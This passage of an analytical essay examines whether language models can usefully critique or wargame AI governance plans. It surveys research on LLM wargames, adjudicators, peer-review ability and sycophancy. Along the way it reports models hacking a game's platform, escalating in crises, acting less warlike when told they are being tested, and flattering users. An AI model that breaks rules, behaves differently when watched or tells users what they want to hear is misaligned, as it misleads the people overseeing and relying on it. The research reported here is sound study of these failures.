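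Supporters of these simulations mostly expect only to find moves that planners overlooked and assumptions that fail under pressure. At Johns Hopkins APL, the lab's programme manager says it will amplify expert judgement without replacing it, by exploring many possibilities and pointing out decisions that people should examine closely. Wolfe thinks simulations could help show where allies' interests diverge. Members of an AI treaty, for example, could learn that two of them would respond differently to an ambiguous inspection report, and agree on a procedure before one arrives.

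Proponents are more careful about prediction. Kevin Mather, who leads the Johns Hopkins lab, told SIGNAL Media that how well models can replicate an adversary is "the much harder question". *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had models play out a dispute over Greenland, attributes its results to a particular model with a particular role prompt, not to any state. It cautions that different labels for the same actions might have changed the results. League and Dawson even agree with critics Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that games played only by models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight.

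The limited claim is stronger because a loophole only has to be possible, but it depends on the model producing something new. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. The model seemed to be reproducing history instead of responding to the situation. This is a particular worry for AI treaties, which have no close precedent. A simulated signatory might cheat in the ways that states cheated on nuclear agreements and never try methods that only AI makes possible.

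## The case against relying on either

Sceptics can accept that models are becoming good at strategy and still oppose relying on them. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and concluded that models are rapidly approaching expert skill in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. Less than a year later, Glenn Matlin, the lead author, argued that no wargame using language models should inform policy without much better evidence that it is safe to rely on. The dispute is mostly about what the models' output is evidence of and how busy people will interpret it.

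### Data about models

Panda and Reddie wrote in response to press coverage of Payne's nuclear games. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement where the real world offers little data. They want to learn what players decide, but also how and why, including which intelligence players discount and whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. A debriefing lets players explain their reasoning. Panda and Reddie argue that if models replace the players, the game yields "data on large language models" and little evidence about people. They call this substitution a category error because it treats a wargame as a search for the best move.

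This worry predates language models. Brewer and Blair argued in 1979 that computer simulations of crisis decisions might mislead policymakers because computers could not capture the complexity involved (cited in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, 2024).

Panda and Reddie also give reasons to expect models to be more aggressive than leaders. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in closed meetings that probably never reach the training data. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, offers a similar explanation for the results of her team's experiments, which used older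 models. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she told Politico, according to The Decoder, referring to an American general known for his hawkish views on nuclear weapons.

Training data can't fully explain why models escalate. League and Dawson's models avoided war until the designers gave one side a more demanding goal, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple user-side changes substantially reduced escalation. But the argument doesn't depend on models being aggressive, because if a model always compromised, that would also be evidence about models rather than about the actors they simulate.

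Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that human players hold grudges, forget things, know far less than a model does, and play with survival in mind. A designer can write a grudge into a persona prompt or delete part of a model's memory. However, Cohen finds it unclear what people forget and how much, so a model made to forget would only reflect the designer's assumptions about forgetting. Cohen also doubts that models will follow the rules of a game, citing OpenAI models that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A player that breaks rules may still be useful for finding loopholes in a treaty, provided it breaks the treaty's rules and doesn't hack the game's software.

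### Human stand-ins have the same problem

If a game between models yields data only on models, then a game between Washington analysts would seem to yield data only on those analysts, because an American analyst playing the Chinese leadership isn't a Chinese leader either.

Panda and Reddie have a partial answer. Some findings are about people in general, such as how they cope with missing information or pressure from colleagues. The analyst is a person, so the game provides some evidence on those questions, while a game between models provides almost none. But being human gives the analyst no special authority on what Beijing wants from an AI treaty. A well-read model might do better or worse, and the only way to find out is to compare both with what Chinese officials have done. So the argument holds against claims about how people decide under pressure, but is much weaker against claims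 about a particular government's aims.

The case against relying on either also weakens as governments and companies hand more decisions to models. Cohen makes an exception for strategic decisions that models would actually make, while Panda and Reddie think human control is still the best description of a likely nuclear war. If a company subject to the draft agreement on superintelligence let a model decide how to answer inspectors, the agreement's drafters would need to know how that model behaves.

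The argument barely applies to critics. A reader can check the objection about training in instalments against the draft, whoever raised it. Panda and Reddie themselves support using models to help human players think through an adversary's responses and to find inconsistencies in a scenario before the game. Similarly, according to a Defense One article (2025), AI is relatively sound in wargames on familiar topics, where people can cross-check the results, and most dangerous when someone builds a new system to explore a poorly understood problem. Simulating a world under a superintelligence treaty is clearly a case of the latter.

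Some of a model critic's objections are forecasts. The critic may list "Beijing will never admit American inspectors" alongside drafting errors, but nobody can check that prediction by reading the draft. It deserves no more trust than the same prediction from a simulated Chinese leader.

### Five ways a simulation can mislead

Matlin (2026) observes in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that in open-ended games, the text models produce determines both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin names five ways this can go wrong. The names leave some room for interpretation, so the explanations below are one reading, with hypothetical examples based on the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

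Decision laundering means using a simulation to make a choice someone has already made look like a finding. Suppose a ministry wants to keep the clause that lets a party leave an agreement after 12 months' notice. An official adjusts the personas until few states leave, and the briefing reports that the agreement survived in 90 of 100 simulations. The minister sees a measurement, and nobody has to defend the judgement behind it. A panel of friendly experts could serve the same purpose, but rerunning a simulation until it gives the desired answer is cheaper, and fewer people know about it.

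Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why the adjudicator ruled as it did. Suppose a simulated state stalls a challenge inspection for three days, and the adjudicating model writes that the inspectors found nothing. If the state used the time to move its chips, the draft needs a tighter deadline. But the state's excuse may have swayed the model instead. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees of a role-playing game. The models failed to apply the rules properly 3.6% of the time when players' claims were neutrally worded, and 17% of the time when the claims came with plausible-sounding but spurious reasoning. For GPT-5.4 the difference was about 35 percentage points. A simulated state that argues well might therefore get away with cheating that real inspectors would catch.

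Role collapse happens when agents that should differ start to behave alike or slip back into being helpful assistants. For example, the draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve large training runs. A simulation tests this rule only if the two sides have different interests and suspicions. If one model plays both sides and they agree every time, the designer may conclude that joint approval works smoothly, even though the simulation left out the conflict most likely to block it.

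Escalation-through-adjudication occurs when the adjudicator makes a crisis worse than the players' moves warrant. For example, if a state answers an inquiry two days late, the adjudicator might write that markets have crashed and the other power has put its cyber forces on alert. On the next turn, both players respond to an emergency that neither caused. Payne's rule for accidents had a similar effect, but it was open and its odds were known. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies lessons from wargaming to AI evaluation, cites Downes-Martin's warning that adjudicators are "dominant players" whom people mistake for impartial controllers. He recommends analysing adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as players'.

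Simulated adversaries that lack strategic imagination may miss dangerous moves. For example, if they only copy past arms-control violations, they might never use AI systems that a treaty permits to carry out research that it bans. The game would then test the treaty only against familiar methods of cheating.

Human games have some of these faults too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that one facilitator can often handle all the adjudication in a simple tabletop exercise, and a facilitator's reasons may be just as hard to reconstruct as a model's. Models differ in that one system can play every role, including adjudicator.

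Designers can fix part of this. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a text-based game in which one model translates the player's words into one of a fixed set of operations, ordinary code determines what changes in the game world, and a second model narrates the result without adding facts. The software logs the player's words, the proposed operation and the one the code accepted, so an auditor can see where a ruling came from. But a player can do only what those operations allow, so making a treaty simulation easier to audit this way could make it less imaginative.

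### What a safety case would have to contain

Matlin demands that no such wargame inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without "an auditable safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power. "Auditable" means that an outsider can trace each claim back to its evidence. An earlier article for the Carnegie Council (2024) described guarantees about how models would behave as a bare minimum for military use, and argued that existing methods could not provide them. A safety case is a weaker requirement because it can allow some risk, with an explanation of why that risk is acceptable.

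An argument for relying on a treaty simulation would have to begin with the decision the game is meant to inform. Claiming that the game will suggest ways to split up chips requires very different evidence from claiming that it shows the chip limit will hold. The argument would also have to name a person who is answerable for the conclusion, since decision laundering works by making that person hard to find.

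The case would need a full record of prompts, model versions and rulings, including runs the designers discarded. Companies can change a model without notice, so a result from March may be impossible to reproduce in June. For the adjudication, *Thumb on the scale* cites a British wargaming handbook that calls for a statement of confidence, the reasons for each outcome and red-teaming of the rulings.

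Designers would also have to show that the conclusion survives changes that should not matter. They could reword the prompts, swap the models and replace the adjudicator. They should also test prompts in different languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of a nuclear crisis and had them decide the tenth, varying only the language of the prompt.

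The hardest part of meeting Matlin's condition would be showing that the simulated players resemble the real ones. Designers who only want to find loopholes can mostly skip this. Predicting whether China would stay in the treaty would require a record of Chinese decisions in similar situations, and none exists for a superintelligence treaty. The condition effectively rules out using simulations for such predictions, at least for now.

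Decision-makers have had decades to learn how far to trust human wargames, but only a few years to learn this about models. That is a reason to expect safety cases for models, even though human wargames have long informed policy without them. The organisers of human games rarely meet this standard, which is a good reason to ask more of those games too.

### Testing the models instead

Matlin does endorse using open-ended wargames today for one purpose, to stress-test the models that may influence decisions. In that use, the tester wants data about the models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, puts models in the position of real states facing choices about escalation, nuclear proliferation and arms control. It repeats each question with the answers in random order, and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios to see whether the choice changes. A foreign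 ministry that wanted a model's advice on a suspected treaty violation could first test how often the model recommends an attack.

These tests have a validity problem of their own. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) told models from a panel of 20 that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and all of them became less warlike. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the main consideration. The study does not treat this as proof of deception, but the result means a model may look safer in a test than it will be in use. The experiment on prompt languages had a different problem, because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use and engaged only when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Passing a stress test is therefore rather weak evidence that a model is safe,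 though failing one is a clear warning. Matlin likewise holds that wargames can expose failures but can't serve as the safety case.

### When an author feels the plan has been tested

A long list of fluent objections can make an author feel that a plan has been seriously reviewed. The author may answer a few, dismiss the rest and move on, even though the list may have missed the worst flaw. *Thumb on the scale* cites a working group on wargame validity that contrasted valid games with games that look sound but mislead the people who rely on them, and a language model's critique could mislead in the same way.

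Suppose there is a 50% chance that a draft treaty has a fatal flaw, and that the author recognises the flaw whenever the critic mentions it. If the critic finds such flaws 80% of the time, a review that turns up nothing fatal should lower the author's estimate to about 17%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%. An author who assumes the rate is 80% when it is 20% will be far too confident in the draft, and can't tell which rate is right from the number of objections the critic lists. Five independent reviews at the 20% rate, all finding nothing fatal, would lower the estimate to about 25%. But five runs of the same model may all miss the same flaw, in which case the estimate should stay close to 44%.

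Human reviewers can also create false confidence, since a distinguished name in the acknowledgements is little evidence that the person read the draft closely. But a treaty lawyer will usually admit to knowing nothing about chips, whereas a model will write about both subjects with equal ease. The defence is to measure what the model misses, for example by deleting the rule against splitting up chips from a copy of the draft and checking whether the model flags the omission. That would still test only for flaws somebody has already thought of, so the result would probably overstate the model's ability as a critic.

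This is a reason to stop treating a plan as sound because a model has reviewed it, but not a reason to ignore the model's objections. How much it matters in practice depends on how authors react to those objections. An experiment could give two groups the same flawed plan, show only one group a model's objections, and ask both how likely it is that a serious flaw remains.

The rest of the dispute is also empirical. Researchers can measure how often model critics find the flaws that experts consider serious. For simulations, someone has to show that models match a foreign government's real conduct more closely than the analysts who now play its role, and that they can predict the effects of policies whose results were not in their training data.

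## Whether models find good objections and can tell them from weak ones

Raising objections, finding ones that experts have missed, and recognising which ones matter are separate abilities. GiveWell's language models found a few new problems but could not tell which of their own objections mattered.

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research publicly. Its project *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) set out to have GPT-5 Pro review 59 papers that human experts had already evaluated. The project's *Appendix B — Grant Proposal* proposes measuring the model's coverage (how many of the problems that experts flagged it also finds) and its precision (how many of the problems it raises are real). A later phase uses papers whose human evaluations are not yet public, so the model cannot have seen those evaluations in training.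 Neither measure captures novelty, so somebody has to check whether a point that no expert raised is a mistake or a discovery.

### Overlap with expert reviewers

Most of the evidence comes from peer review of papers and funding applications. In an early study, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's comments sometimes overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other (summarised in Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026, *Beyond Human-Likeness*). The result looked encouraging, but the standard is modest because reviewers of the same paper often raise different points.

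*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Sheng, 2025) reports that in the same research by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4 commented on a paper's implications about seven times as often as human reviewers did, but on its novelty less than a tenth as often. Li and colleagues also tested an older Gemini model on 246 information systems articles and found its comments consistent but "hardly insightful". Both models are now far behind the best ones, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

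Human and model reviews still differ in emphasis in newer work, though. Yang and colleagues compared the two for papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They split the reviews into individual criticisms and questions, then classified each by topic and by how the reviewer supported it. Human reviewers more often criticised a paper's framing or significance and asked questions that pointed towards a revision. Models more often spelled out the evidence and reasoning behind a criticism, and asked questions that sought deeper explanations or connected several parts of the paper. For 600 of the papers, Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that stressed the concerns of expert reviewers, such as whether the problem was important. This closed some of the gaps but mainly made the models do more of what they already did.

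The study classifies comments but doesn't establish which were correct. If the pattern carries over to a treaty, its drafters should expect well-argued objections to particular clauses and fewer objections to the whole approach. A model might write a detailed paragraph on the notice period for inspections without addressing whether limits on computation are the right thing to inspect.

### Flaws that researchers planted

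Comparing models with experts doesn't help when the experts have missed a flaw too. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, avoided this problem by planting the flaws themselves. They took six real applications to a British research council and devised 42 ways to damage them, such as inflating the budget, removing key staff or deleting the explanations of acronyms. They also altered some of the funder's calls for proposals so that the applications no longer fitted.

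A language model then reviewed the damaged versions by reading the whole application at once, reading it section by section, or playing a council of five personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. The personas wrote separate reviews and ranked one another's, and a chair combined the results. Three other models judged whether each review identified the planted flaw. The table gives the share of reviews that fully identified it, calculated from the study's counts.

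| Type of flaw | Whole application | Section by section | Council of personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funder's call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Expected impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Competence of the team | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All | 15% | 28% | 14% |

Thorne and colleagues found an overall detection rate of 21.2%, counting partial identifications as half. Reading section by section worked best, while the council did no better than a single reading despite using far more computation. The section-by-section scores were also more consistent, with about half of their variation reflecting real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single reading and 11% for the council. Someone reviewing a long treaty with a model would probably get better results by giving it one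 group of related articles at a time.

These rates are weak evidence of what the best models can do. Thorne and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a small model that could run on an isolated machine, because the applications were confidential. A current frontier model might find many more of the flaws, but a ministry with a secret negotiating text might also have to use a small model.

The poor result on clarity suggests that a model reviewing a draft treaty could miss loopholes. Thorne and colleagues think the model missed undefined terms because developers train models to fill in gaps and resolve ambiguity, so it inferred what the author probably meant. That is usually helpful, but a lawyer hunting for a loophole looks for readings the author didn't intend. If a treaty never defines a training run, for example, a charitable reader will assume a sensible definition and overlook that a developer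 could get around the treaty by training in instalments.

### Objections that experts did not raise

Thorne and colleagues also compared the model's reviews of two undamaged proposals with those of the original experts, four for each proposal. Depending on the method of review, 77% to 87% of the model's claims matched none of the experts' claims. Similarly, 82% of the experts' claims were missing from the model's reviews. Only about 2% of claims contradicted one another, so the two kinds of review mostly complemented each other.

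Much of what the model added was of doubtful value. For instance, it raised detailed points about data protection and environmental sustainability where the human reviewers had simply judged the ethics section adequate. Experienced reviewers who rated the claims also tended to agree more with the model's praise than with its criticism, which is a serious shortcoming in a tool meant mainly to criticize. They showed the same tendency, though less strongly, with claims by human reviewers.

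GiveWell's trial measures novelty better because people who knew the subject checked every objection. Six of the 17 objections worth investigating were new to them. But neither study shows how a model compares with one more human reviewer. A fifth expert would also have raised points that the first four hadn't, and some of those might have mattered more than the model's.

A model can also raise a good objection without understanding it. Cooper and colleagues found that models occasionally seemed to make a correct point "by accident" and then missed its significance in the sentences that followed. An expert can supply the better argument, but a less expert reader may discard the point because the explanation is muddled.

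### Rating arguments

Cooper and colleagues' dataset is the most direct test of whether models can recognise a good objection. It contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated some.

Each critique has seven ratings, mostly on a scale from 0 to 1:

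- centrality, or how much the position depends on the issue under attack
- strength, or how successful the attack is
- correctness, or how far the critique's claims are true
- clarity
- dead weight, or how much of the text has nothing to do with criticising the position
- single issue, or how far the critique sticks to one problem
- an overall score

Cooper and colleagues advise against using centrality or strength alone, because raters often can't tell which of them a fault belongs to. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails some vital criterion. It does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important. One rater might call this a central attack that fails, with a centrality of 0.9 and a strength of 0.2. Another might call it a successful attack on something peripheral, with a centrality of 0.2 and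 a strength of 0.9. The two raters agree about the critique, and multiplying their ratings gives 0.18 either way. The product also makes sense as a measure of damage, since an objection has to be both central and strong to threaten a plan.

One example shows how a model can go wrong. Many philosophers hold that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. The position in the dataset claims to refute this with an argument. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

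A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if Bertie had no such duty. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "an excellent critique". A better critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true then, among other things, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1.

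Claude Opus 4 noted the relevant fact, that the first premise describes a belief, but still said that the premise "smuggles in" moral content. Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes, but a fairly typical case of a model reaching the wrong conclusion without much thought. The bad critique resembles a familiar and often correct objection, and a model could easily make a similar mistake about a treaty.

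### How close the models came to the raters

Cooper and colleagues ranked the models as judges by giving them pairs of critiques of the same position. A model received no penalty for ordering a pair correctly and a penalty equal to the difference between the human scores for getting it wrong, so preferring a critique rated 0.2 to one rated 0.9 brought a penalty of 0.7. The average penalty was 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.146 for the older GPT-4o and 0.173 for random guessing. Random guessing should incur about half of the maximum possible penalty, so GPT-5 incurred roughly 23% of the maximum and GPT-4o 42%. Newer and larger models generally did better.

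Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they reasoned at length first. Reasoning helped in six pairs, hurt in three and had no effect in one, and most of the changes were small. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy.

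GPT-5 was still less accurate than a second human rater. On a measure that combines the different ratings, three people's scores differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.139 to 0.159, while GPT-5's scores for the same critiques differed by 0.204 to 0.211. Cooper and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance. Models have improved a lot since then, so the best may well have closed the gap on this dataset.

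A model that closed this gap might still not be good at judging objections, because it could score well partly by recognising style. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Models were also worse at giving absolute scores than at ranking. By one standard measure of error, only a few of the best models did better than giving every critique the average score. A model's score of 0.9 for an objection to a treaty therefore means little, although its ranking of several objections may be useful.

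Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings in a test set with the best models' judgements in view. The judgements seemed to help only slightly compared with simply looking again.

### Approving designs that experts reject

Someone short of time may skip the list of objections and ask the model whether the plan is sound. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, with the results left out. It used the original reviewers' scores to label 458 proposals unsound and 641 sound, and excluded those in between. Twelve models judged whether each proposal's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a harsher one that told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

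| | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of 12 models, harsher prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, harsher prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, harsher prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% |

A model that can tell good designs from bad ones should approve the good ones much more often. On average, the gap in approval rates was 17.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 16.3 with the harsher one, so the harsher prompt made the models stricter but no more discerning. Claude Opus 4.6 did get better at separating the two groups with the harsher prompt, while GPT-5.4 rejected every design.

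These rates imply that a verdict is more informative when it goes against the model's usual tendency. Suppose that half the proposals in a pile are sound. With the ordinary prompt and the average rates, a proposal that the model approves has a 55% chance of being sound, barely above the 50% it started with, while a proposal that it rejects has a 76% chance of being unsound. With the harsher prompt, an approved proposal has a 65% chance of being sound, and a rejected one has only a 56% chance of being unsound.

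The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had seen the full papers, including results that the models never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models received, one researcher for each. With the ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound, which is lower than the rate under the reviewers' labels but still more than half.

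### Choosing between research proposals

A strategist with several workable plans has to decide which deserves the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar judgement about AI safety research. The team collected 93 proposals by human researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. The model then produced 135 new proposals from 45 questions, some of which the team had written. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

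Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They allowed each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

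Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time before discussion, counting judgements made with any level of confidence. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Most pairs therefore had no expert consensus for a model to match. Experts on AI treaties may well disagree even more, since they come from different fields and want different things.

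Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that answered the original question well, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, not far below the human estimate. Its score also rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, which suggests that extra reasoning can help some newer models with such questions.

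Readers fairly objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the models wrote fairly short answers and could not search the web. Readers also fairly objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to one another before settling on their scores. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that "pairs of researchers, after a discussion" would describe the human side more precisely, but argued that a capable model should gain more from extra reasoning than from a scripted discussion.

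By August 2026, general progress in AI had not brought clear progress on this test. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so these low scores may be bad luck. The models may also have used different criteria from the researchers.

Models can show good research judgement in some settings. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model then designed the next one. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. In this test, the model could see from the experimental results where it was wrong. Models get no such feedback in TASTE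 or when they assess a treaty that nobody has signed.

In political science, which is closer to governance, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in peer reviews, where models were better at developing an argument than at judging what was important.

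### From research proposals to treaties

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of experts' and models' objections to governance plans, so all of this evidence is indirect. Research proposals are a reasonable substitute in one respect, because reviewers have to judge them before anyone knows the results. Cooper and colleagues' dataset includes arguments about politics and AI safety, so it is closer in subject, but most of its positions are much shorter and simpler than a treaty.

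The main difference is that a research plan usually fails because its author made a mistake, while a treaty also has to withstand people who are trying to break it. None of these tests measures whether a model can find the most advantageous way to cheat. Machine learning reviewers also share more standards for what counts as bad work than treaty experts do. For example, they agree that testing a system on data it has already seen makes for a bad experiment.

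The results therefore probably carry over better to drafting faults, which a reader can check against the text, than to judgments about which of ten faults would make the treaty fail. Readers have no comparable way to check those judgments, and TASTE gives little reason to trust a model to make them.

A direct test would be feasible. Treaty lawyers, chip engineers and specialists on China could each criticise several draft agreements, and models could criticise the same drafts. An editor would rewrite all the objections in one style, since Cooper and colleagues found that raters could often recognise a model's writing. Other experts would rate each objection without knowing its source. The organisers could then count the strong objections that only the models had found and compare that number with how many one more human reviewer would have added. If four experts each spent ten minutes on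 every one of 200 objections, the rating would take about 133 hours in total.

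## Whether prompting can make a model disagree in earnest

A user can test whether a model disagrees in earnest by checking what its objection depends on, which the model's tone doesn't reveal. An earnest critic's verdict changes when the plan changes, and stays the same when only the author's name, the wording of the request or the user's mood is different. Models often fail this test, both by going easy on a plan because the user seems to like it and by finding fault with a sound plan because the user seems to want criticism.

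### Why a model goes easy on its user

Some direct evidence supports the usual explanation that people reward agreement when they compare a model's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 such comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raises an answer's chance of winning by about 6%, according to the summary in *PARROT* (2025).

Much of the tendency seems to arise before preference training, though. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Just before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did just after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of flattery in personal advice, scores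 rose most when developers trained the models on example answers, from 41–53% to 75–84%. Commercial developers rarely release these intermediate copies, so outsiders can't check whether the largest models follow the same pattern. If they do, a ministry could not avoid sycophancy just by choosing a model with little preference training.

### How researchers measure it

Some tests challenge a model after it has answered. In an experiment cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), simply asking "are you sure?" made ten models change an average of 46% of their answers. Changing an answer is a fault only if the first one was right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models can reason in full, they correct mistakes more often than they abandon right answers. Recent models also do well on older tests of this kind. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), 22 of 24 results were 0% sycophantic.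 In a small sample from the same study, however, models heard a moral dispute from each party in turn and, at least 60% of the time, told both that they were not in the wrong.

A stricter method keeps the wording of the case the same and changes only which side the user is on. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote up 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates over washing-up, with a full statement from each party. They labelled one statement "my side" and the other "their side", then swapped the labels. For GPT-4.1, the swap shifted the log-odds of siding with a given party by 9.3 on average. If a model would otherwise be evenly split on a dispute, a shift that large takes it from 99% for one party to 99% for the other. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a version for international conflicts,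 which adds a line saying that the user is a law student from either the aggressor's country or the target's. A foreign ministry could test a draft treaty this way, changing only the user's stated country to see whether the model's objections change.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, some released as late as autumn 2026, on everyday choices such as what to name a cat. Many newer models agree less when the user asks a leading question. Compared with a neutral question, "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models seem to resist the leading phrasing but still follow the user's preference.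 A plan's author nearly always reveals a preference, if only by arguing for the plan.

Sycophancy may do less harm than these figures suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make economic choices with or without a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, a tilt close to the average of 102 other models. It still brought people whose initial leanings were opposed closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive them apart. Apparently the chatbot told people things they had not considered, despite its slant. In a writing experiment reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the final drafts of people who got flattery did not detectably differ in quality from those of people who got objective feedback. We can't infer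 much from either result about an author who has spent months on a treaty and has to defend it, but both suggest that even a somewhat sycophantic critic can be worth consulting.

### Ordering the model to argue against the plan

The obvious remedy is devil's-advocate prompting, which tells the model to argue against the plan whatever its own assessment. Organisations have long given this job to people, and the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found it a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees. In one of her experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants who favoured low compensation in a case read arguments from other people, including two who agreed with them and one who argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had assigned that role. The arguments were identical in both conditions. *Devil's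 advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the assigned dissent mainly led participants to think of more support for what they already believed. In the researchers' follow-up, people came up with more and better solutions when the dissent was sincere. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

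Because the arguments were the same, this finding is about how listeners respond. An author who knows that a prompt ordered the criticism may dismiss it, however good it is. Assigned dissent can still help with planning. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group sets a plan against a counterplan built on opposite assumptions. Among 25 groups working on a messy planning task, those with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer. The comparison did not include sincere dissenters.

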